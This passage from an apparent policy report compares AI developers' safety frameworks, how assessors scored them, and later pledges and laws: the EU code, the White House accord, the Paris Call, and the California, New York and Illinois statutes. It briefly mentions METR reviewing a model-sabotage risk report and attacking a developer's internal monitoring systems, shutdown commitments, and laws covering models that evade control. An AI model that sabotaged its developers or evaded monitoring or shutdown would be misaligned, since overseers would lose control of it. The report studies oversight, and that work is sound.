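Companies did worst on the parts of the threshold commitment that involve giving reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for deciding how much risk it would accept. Almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance for that decision. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised both an explanation and outside input, so they fell short of their own promises and not only of what SaferAI would like to see.

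Companies were better at giving examples. Meta described specific scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. xAI listed five steps in developing a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should refuse detailed help. SaferAI considered this the best published example of its kind, though xAI ranked in the bottom half overall.

### Four independent assessments

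The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, published its assessment of the original 16 signatories on 19 February 2025, just after the deadline. It found that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of their promise. This standard shows whether a company kept the whole pledge, but it puts Mistral, which published nothing, in the same group as Meta, which published a framework with gaps.

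Only 7 of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison covered drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests, making it the least common element. This is a serious omission, because a company that doesn't draw out those capabilities may never find that its model has crossed a threshold. The comparison does not rank companies or judge the quality of their policies.

SaferAI's assessment is the most detailed. It gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Its criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and SaferAI calls them aspirational, so low scores were likely. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting what others have already published.

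The 12 companies in SaferAI's assessment did worst on items that critics don't usually mention. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. Only G42 had a management committee dedicated to risk. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety frameworks as one of six areas in its index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its panel had seven experts, but not all of them graded every area. For frameworks, the graders considered how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and could weight these four factors as they saw fit.

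| Company | Stelling and colleagues (overall score) | Future of Life Institute (framework grade) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
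| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The two assessments agree on the top two and on xAI's place below the other large developers. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which then came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 generously.

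Assessors disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind did better. SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point higher, while AI Lab Watch, an earlier project that also covered wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the text of the frameworks, where Meta was more explicit about its threat scenarios and Google DeepMind used more discretionary language.

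The Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai a D- although it had no framework to assess. They gave it some credit for signing commitments and having a dedicated safety team. Anyone who sees only the grade could assume that Z.ai had published a poor framework.

Academic work has added little to these scores so far. Stelling and colleagues identified two earlier papers that proposed criteria for grading frameworks. One proposed seven criteria and grades from A to F, but neither paper applied its criteria to any company.

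### Thresholds, halting and outside audit

Critics often name three gaps in the frameworks: measurable thresholds, conditions for halting, and outside audit. The evidence is strongest for the first.

#### Measurable thresholds

Most companies define thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (real help to someone planning an attack) without saying how much help is meaningful. A rare exception is OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months. Outsiders would know what to look for, though they could disagree about what counts as a generation.

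Companies give numbers even less often for safeguards. None scored above 10% on stating how well its protections against misuse must perform, for instance by setting a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. A company can therefore announce that a model has reached a threshold and that its safeguards are adequate, but outsiders cannot test the claim about safeguards against a standard set in advance.

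There had been some progress by mid-2026. In April, Meta added benchmark scores that help determine when a model counts as high-risk for cyberattacks, but it disclosed no such scores for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's thresholds were still entirely qualitative.

Numerical thresholds are not always an improvement, however. xAI measures biological and chemical risk with a set of benign and restricted questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's numerical thresholds were not linked to particular threat scenarios or safeguards. The thresholds are measurable, but it is unclear what xAI would do if a model crossed one.

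#### Halting

Of the 12 frameworks, 11 had at least one kind of condition for halting, but companies keep control of every decision a halt would depend on. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the leadership can reject its advice. A board committee can then reverse the leadership's decision, which is more of a check than most companies offer.

The Institute could not identify which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Meta leaves the decision to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk. At both companies, the people who decide whether to halt a model may also be responsible for releasing it.

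#### Outside audit

Several companies' safety frameworks fall short on external audit, but internal audit is missing more often than critics suggest. For external audit and review, SaferAI gave G42 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got 10%. The highest score for internal audit was Microsoft's 50%. The Seoul commitments don't require either kind of audit.

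The audits also differ in what they cover. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework, and OpenAI's audits cover its security controls. Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe, so an auditor could confirm that it wrote a risk report on time without judging whether the report was right.

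The Institute described this review as a positive change from Anthropic's earlier commitments. The commitment was worth keeping, but Stelling and colleagues had already found a promise of roughly annual reviews, with the same limit, in the May 2025 version.

Anthropic has let outsiders examine more than its procedures. In 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports, as well as a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These exercises are better evidence than a yearly check on procedure, and the vulnerabilities suggest that METR was not merely endorsing Anthropic's account. They also show that frameworks alone don't give a full picture of outside involvement.

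### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was close to the promise the company had made in Seoul.

The commitment already had two weaknesses. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if necessary but was less definite about models already in use, and it had not defined the safeguards for its next safety level, ASL-4. SaferAI therefore gave it only 50% on halting, which was still the joint highest score.

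Anthropic also wrote in version 2.2 that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further in version 3.0. According to the Institute, it replaced its binding unilateral commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it explicitly did not commit to following on its own. The Institute's reviewers described its new position on pausing as "consideration" that depends on what competitors do. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.2, from April 2026.

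| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Specific safeguards that Anthropic will apply itself, alongside more ambitious recommendations for the industry |
| Competitors | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the same danger | Anthropic may partly justify going ahead by comparing its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' |
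| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | The same two officers, but the board and the Trust must also approve if the comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries | Risk reports every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model |

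Anthropic justifies comparing itself with competitors by arguing that pausing alone might do little to reduce the danger to the public if others are about to release equally dangerous models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

This argument has some merit, because a pause that merely let a less careful developer take the lead could leave the world no safer. But every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each promise to pause only when the other four do, none of them has to go first. The Institute adds that the companies have not defined what would trigger a joint pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

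The Seoul text has no exception for competitors. Anthropic published numbered versions of its policy, so outsiders can see what it changed. But nobody has the job of deciding whether the new approach still manages risks effectively, as the pledge requires.

Anthropic's revision weakened the commitment that could have stopped it from taking a risk, but strengthened its commitments to disclose risk. Regular risk reports give outsiders more to examine than reports tied to a model's release. The extra approvals also make it harder for two executives to rely on a competitor's behaviour without anyone else agreeing.

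### Revisions by other companies

The Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative. This reading of the general direction is reasonable, but some of the changes go further than others.

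OpenAI's April 2025 revision is the most limited of them. It lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The company also kept its promise to halt development at the highest level of capability. The public acknowledgement is particularly useful because outsiders would know when OpenAI used the exception, though OpenAI would still judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

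Google DeepMind's promise already depended on competitors before the 2026 debate. In its February 2025 framework, published just before the summit in France, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Google therefore published its framework on time but left open whether it would follow it.

The reviewers said Meta had backslid on pausing, but in April 2026 it also broadened its highest risk level, "critical". The level now covers cases where continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, not only those where a model would uniquely enable one, so it should apply to more models. A company can thus tighten a threshold and loosen its response to crossing it in the same revision, and a single grade would not show both changes.

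xAI changed its thresholds at a more awkward moment. Its draft framework contained specific limits on a model's capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those limits, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. The limits had only ever been in a draft, so xAI did not break a final commitment, and the timing alone does not prove that Grok 4 was the reason. But anyone who read only the final version would not know that the model had crossed a line the company had once proposed.

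xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. Its final framework sets numerical limits mainly on the risk that remains after safeguards, and even these do not settle whether xAI will release a model. The company wrote that the expected benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies.

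## Choosing which pledge, or which chapter, to sign

Companies start selecting which commitments to take on when they decide what to sign, before they write any framework or report. In July 2025, xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter of a three-chapter European code of practice.

### The EU code's three chapters

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other groups. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods.

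| Chapter | Which companies it concerns | What signatories agree to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | Document each model on a standard form |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting websites' instructions to the programs that collect training data |
| Safety and security | The few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk | Write a safety framework, decide what level of risk is acceptable, assess models against it, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

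Of the three chapters, the safety chapter is closest to the Seoul commitments, but it is stricter about involving outsiders. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents to a regulator and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test their models.

### Who signed the code

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller European firms. It listed xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only.

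The list used to be longer. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission still listed a small firm called Accexible in April 2026, but not in September. The Commission doesn't say why it removes names; a firm may have closed or stopped providing models. The seven companies that Euronews named, including Google and OpenAI, were all still on the list.

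The figure of 21 is also a poor measure of how many companies accepted the safety duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the safety chapter is optional for companies that have no model with systemic risk and don't intend to develop one. The chapter would therefore require very little of most of the small firms on the list, and the signatures that matter for safety are those of the handful of companies with the most advanced models.

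Meta is the best-known company to have refused the whole code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four still have to comply with the AI Act for any general-purpose models they offer in the EU.

### The reasons companies gave

Google signed the code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI said that a portion of the Act and the code promoted safety, but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

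Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He objected to the code as a whole, so his statement does not show which chapter Meta minded most. If Meta had objected only to the copyright chapter, it could have signed the other two.

xAI's choice runs against the view that safety is what companies skip. It is the only company the Commission lists as having signed part of the code, and it rejected transparency and copyright. No leading developer accepted those two chapters and left out safety.

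However, the safety chapter was probably less of a burden on xAI than the others would have been. xAI had already drafted the framework it promised in Seoul, so it was committed to much of the same work. The copyright chapter would have limited how it collected training data, which every developer needs in large amounts. If so, xAI avoided the commitments that would have interfered most with its business.

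xAI did not escape the law by leaving out two chapters. The Commission notes that it has to show in some other adequate way that it meets the Act's obligations on transparency and copyright. Nor does its signature show that its safety work is good, and SaferAI gave its final framework a low score.

Companies also had practical reasons to sign the EU code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign, so the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so. But a company that expects a lower fine may sign a chapter it cares little about, which makes a signature on the EU code weaker evidence of a company's priorities than a signature that brings no legal benefit.

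### Three pledges after Seoul

#### The Paris summit declaration

The next AI summit after Seoul was in Paris in February 2025, just as the companies' safety frameworks were due. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China, France and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

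The British government objected that the declaration was too thin. *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott's slides on the summit, records its complaint that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In a shorter statement, quoted by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, the government said it would only sign initiatives in the UK's national interest. The American objection was closer to the opposite, with Vice President JD Vance warning the summit against excessive regulation of AI.

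The two refusals look identical on a list of signatories, but if Britain's explanation was sincere, its refusal, at least, was not an attempt to avoid commitments on safety.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers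 intend). The administration announced no means of enforcement, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

One of the signatories, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he circulated a draft before the lunch at which the executives agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Two people familiar with the meeting said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

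A company that drafts a pledge can be more selective than one that fills in a form, because it can leave an item out of the pledge altogether. Meta had refused the EU code a year earlier, and the accord contains nothing on copyright. The accord still has some value, because Meta, Google and xAI used it to promise outside audits, which their own safety frameworks had barely covered.

The accord had no timetable until December, when the companies agreed to dates after meeting the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have an independent board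 committee meet to review compliance.

Outsiders should be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, if the companies name them. It will be harder to judge how useful the audits are. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company has an extra month after hiring its auditor to settle the internal standards for its controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company meets standards it wrote itself. Anthropic's yearly review of its own procedures has a similar weakness.

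#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mentions loss of control over AI as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having mechanisms to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.

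The Dutch government's page lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan. The Canadian government gave the same names as Stanciuc in a statement reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, and said the declaration is open to new signatories. Later signings could explain the three extra governments on the Dutch page, but not the absence of Sakana AI.

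If the Dutch list is right, the UK signed a text on loss of control and weapons 21 months after refusing a vaguer one in the same city. This would support the explanation the UK gave in 2025. The United States signed neither text, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the November discussions.

### The same companies, different pledges

Eight large American companies had all signed the Seoul commitments. They then made quite different choices.

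| Company | EU code (2025) | White House accord (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes, through SpaceX | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed everything. They also had the two highest scores for their safety frameworks, so at least in this small group, the companies with the best-rated frameworks were the most willing to sign.

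The refusals are harder to interpret. Microsoft sent Satya Nadella and Amazon sent Jeff Bezos to the White House lunch, but neither company signed the accord. They probably did not find its contents too demanding, because both had signed the EU code, which has more detailed duties and is backed by a regulator. Google's absence from the Paris Call is similarly puzzling. By contrast, Meta and Nvidia signed only the pledge that their chief executives had helped to shape.

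A study of only one of these pledges would be misleading about several companies. For example, Meta looks more committed than Microsoft under the White House accord but less committed under either of the European texts.

### What the pledges contain

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Paris summit declaration (February 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
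| Signed by | 20 companies | 58 countries, by one count | 6 companies and the US president | 9 governments and 9 companies, on the Dutch list |
| Risk thresholds | Yes, set by each company | No | Not among the four steps | No |
| Promise to halt | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below a threshold | No | Not among the four steps | Partial: a means of shutting models down, but no conditions for using it |
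| Outside testing | Partial: companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | No | Partial: an auditor assesses internal controls | Partial: independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incident reporting | No specific duty | No | Not among the four steps | Partial: signatories support sharing information on serious incidents |
| Deadline | February 2025 | No | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later | No |
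| Notable absentees | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | United States, United Kingdom | Amazon, Microsoft | United States, China, Google, Meta |

Unlike the other pledges, the Paris summit declaration was signed only by governments and international bodies. Governments would not be expected to set risk thresholds for models they do not build, so the declaration's lack of thresholds is weak evidence that companies were retreating. It is more significant that the declaration contained nothing concrete on AI risks, as Knott points out, and did not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at the first summit.

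#### Shutdown without a threshold

The Paris Call and the Seoul commitments each contain half of a useful promise to halt. In Seoul, companies said when they would stop, but they did not promise to build any particular means of stopping a system already running. In the Paris Call, they promised a means of shutting systems down but did not say when they would use it, so a company could fully meet that commitment without ever using its shutdown mechanism.

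The shutdown commitment does have the advantage of explicitly covering training and internal use, stages at which several companies' frameworks had no conditions for halting. An outside engineer with enough access could also test whether a shutdown mechanism works, but it is hard to test in advance whether executives would give up a profitable model.

#### Strong and weak wording on outside testing

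The Paris Call has two passages on outside evaluation. In the stronger one, signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to independent third-party evaluation. The passage specific to developers is much more cautious and calls for them to support independent evaluation where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably read this wording as permission to carry on as before.

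Where a country has no recognised standard, there is nothing to comply with strictly, so the stronger passage will matter most in places that already have rules or are about to write them.

#### Incidents

The wording on incidents weakens in the same way. The signatories are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but in the details they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. This is still more than the Seoul commitments contained, and incident reporting was one of the vaguest subjects in the large developers' Hiroshima reports. Governments made their own, firmer promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

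### Whether later pledges ask for less

None of the three later pledges sets a threshold or commits a company to withhold a dangerous model. The trend is less clear on outside checks. The White House accord commits companies to hire an auditor, which is firmer than the Seoul wording. It also now has dates and a task force that has met the companies about them, neither of which the 2023 White House commitments ever had.

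#### Dropped to gain signatures

One explanation is that organisers removed the demanding items so that more actors would sign. The evidence is strongest for the 2025 summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Presentations on companies' safety frameworks took place off site, in hotels around Paris.

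Weakening the text had mixed results in gaining signatures. China and India signed, but the United States did not, and the UK refused partly because so little was left in it. A government that wants the widest support cannot assume that a weaker text will always get it.

The White House accord fits this explanation better. Its signatories include Meta, xAI and Nvidia, none of which signed the Paris Call, and its four steps required no company to set a limit on its models. The drafting history suggests that the companies never had to negotiate the removal of harder items, because the draft came from one of them. According to Rugaber and colleagues, signatories were already doing some of the steps or had already promised to.

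The organisers of the Paris Call kept its wording soft and still failed to attract Google, Meta, the United States or China. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. But LawZero, the safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, supported it, as did SaferAI, which had given companies low scores for their frameworks. Both presumably thought a weak agreement was better than none.

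#### Moved into law and other agreements

The other explanation is that the demanding items moved into texts with more force. Another RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, took this more hopeful view soon after the 2025 summit. It cited "promising advances" in managing the risks of frontier models in the first drafts of the EU code, as well as progress at the summit's side events. The final code supported this view, because companies that sign its safety chapter have to decide what risk is acceptable and go ahead with a model only if it meets their criteria, which is close to the Seoul promise.

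The list of signatories gives this explanation some support. Seven of the nine companies on the Dutch list for the Paris Call had also signed the EU code, all but Hugging Face and Synthesia. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which develop large models, had already accepted thresholds in Europe, so repeating them in the Paris Call would have added little. The declaration also cites the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process as groundwork, so its drafters presented it as an addition to those texts rather than a replacement.

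This explanation works much less well for the White House accord. The accord says it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Thresholds and halting promises had not moved from this accord into a federal law, because no such law existed.

Both explanations are partly right, but for different companies. A company that signed the EU's safety chapter has replaced a loose promise with a more detailed one, at least for models it offers in Europe. Meta signed neither the EU code nor the Paris Call. Its promise to halt a dangerous model still rests mainly on the Seoul commitments and on its own framework, which it can revise.

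## Laws that turn published safety promises into duties

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the current version of their safety framework, even if they can revise it at any time. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The legislatures of California and New York gave almost the same reason for acting: major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but not all of them provided information that was "consistent and sufficient".

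A voluntary statement can gain legal force in three ways. A statute can require a company to publish a safety policy, follow it and not lie about it. A regulator can accept that a company follows a voluntary code as evidence that the company is obeying a binding law. Consumer-protection law can make a company liable for a deceptive safety claim, even where no AI law applies.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, states that independent experts test each of its major models, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. If the statement is in the framework Larkfield published under California law, the state could seek a penalty for not following it. If Larkfield had signed the EU code, the European Commission could stop accepting its signature as evidence of compliance and investigate whether it had met its legal duty to evaluate the model. If the statement was likely to mislead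 customers, a state attorney general could also sue for deception.

### Statutes that require a framework

California's SB 53 applies mainly to "large frontier developers". The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on catastrophic risk.

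The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, third-party assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Most of these subjects were already in the Seoul commitments.

The biggest difference is that SB 53 legally requires a company to comply with its own framework, while the Seoul commitments only have it pledge to do so. A company that breaks that pledge faces no penalty, but one that violates SB 53 can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue.

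SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, and only large developers face the civil penalty.

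SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim about bias tests or privacy, both subjects of the White House commitments, would therefore normally fall outside the law.

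#### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The most useful difference is that California asks companies to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. New York also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation and assigns a new office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law.

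Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when the governor signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties, to publish a framework and have it audited, start on 1 January 2028. The whistleblower rules and a duty to register with the state start in 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

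Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are with one another. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. On frameworks, Davis Wright Tremaine's description is closer, because a company that wrote enough detail to satisfy New York could use much the same document in all three states.

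#### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

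The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, so officials may know no more about the audit than the public does.

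Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is largely right, but the auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, not whether its model is safe. Because the law lets each company write its own framework, a company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

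The Illinois audit should still be more thorough than Anthropic's yearly review of its own procedures. The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks, including the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who does the job properly would have to check whether the company's public account of its risks is accurate.

### Codes that serve as evidence

The EU AI Act gives legal weight to a voluntary code of practice. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider of general-purpose models may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, until a European standard is available.

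Signing the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but does not make it immune from enforcement. A formal European standard would go further by creating a legal presumption of compliance. If a signatory ignores the code, it loses its easiest argument that it complies, but the Commission must still establish a breach of the Act itself before it can fine the company for one.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

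Under the AI Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. If a company offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. A company can also face a fine just for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whereas no one who reads a vague Hiroshima report can impose a similar penalty.

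California and New York may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as a substitute for their own rules if it is at least as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead. After that, failing to follow the text violates state law, even if the text is only guidance. Illinois lets a suitable federal text replace compliance with its whole act, provided the text also requires independent audits.

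A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let companies comply with part of it by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. If other places copied this approach, signing or refusing the European code would have consequences well beyond Europe.

### Deception law

Consumer-protection law covers many more statements than the AI statutes do. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Florida has a similar law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Neither law requires the state to show that a claim was about catastrophic risk or appeared in a published framework, so the state could base a case on a blog post about secure testing.

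The Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance law also allow broader remedies than SB 53, which provides for a money penalty when a company breaks its framework. Under these two laws, the attorney general can ask a court to order changes, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits.

The penalty for each violation is much smaller, however. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports it as $2,500 per defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The total therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

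Deception law works best against specific factual claims. A court can check whether a company monitored its models as it said it did, but "we take safety very seriously" is hard to prove false. Companies with the vaguest self-reports may therefore face the least legal risk under it.

### What each law does about skipped items

The table covers the items that companies most often left out or answered vaguely under the voluntary schemes. "Optional" means a company can comply without doing what the item describes, although it may have to disclose that it does not.

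| Item | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Optional; companies describe their use of third-party assessments, with redactions allowed | Optional, but the description must be detailed; redactions allowed | Required yearly from 2028; redactions allowed in the report | No audit duty; the Commission can evaluate models itself |
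| Incident reports | Within 15 days; confidential | Within 72 hours; confidential | Within 72 hours; confidential | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk |
| Risk thresholds | Required, but each company sets the level; redactions allowed | As in California, but described in detail | As in California, from 2028 | Companies must assess and reduce systemic risk; no duty to publish thresholds |
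| Promise to halt | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional, but the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn |
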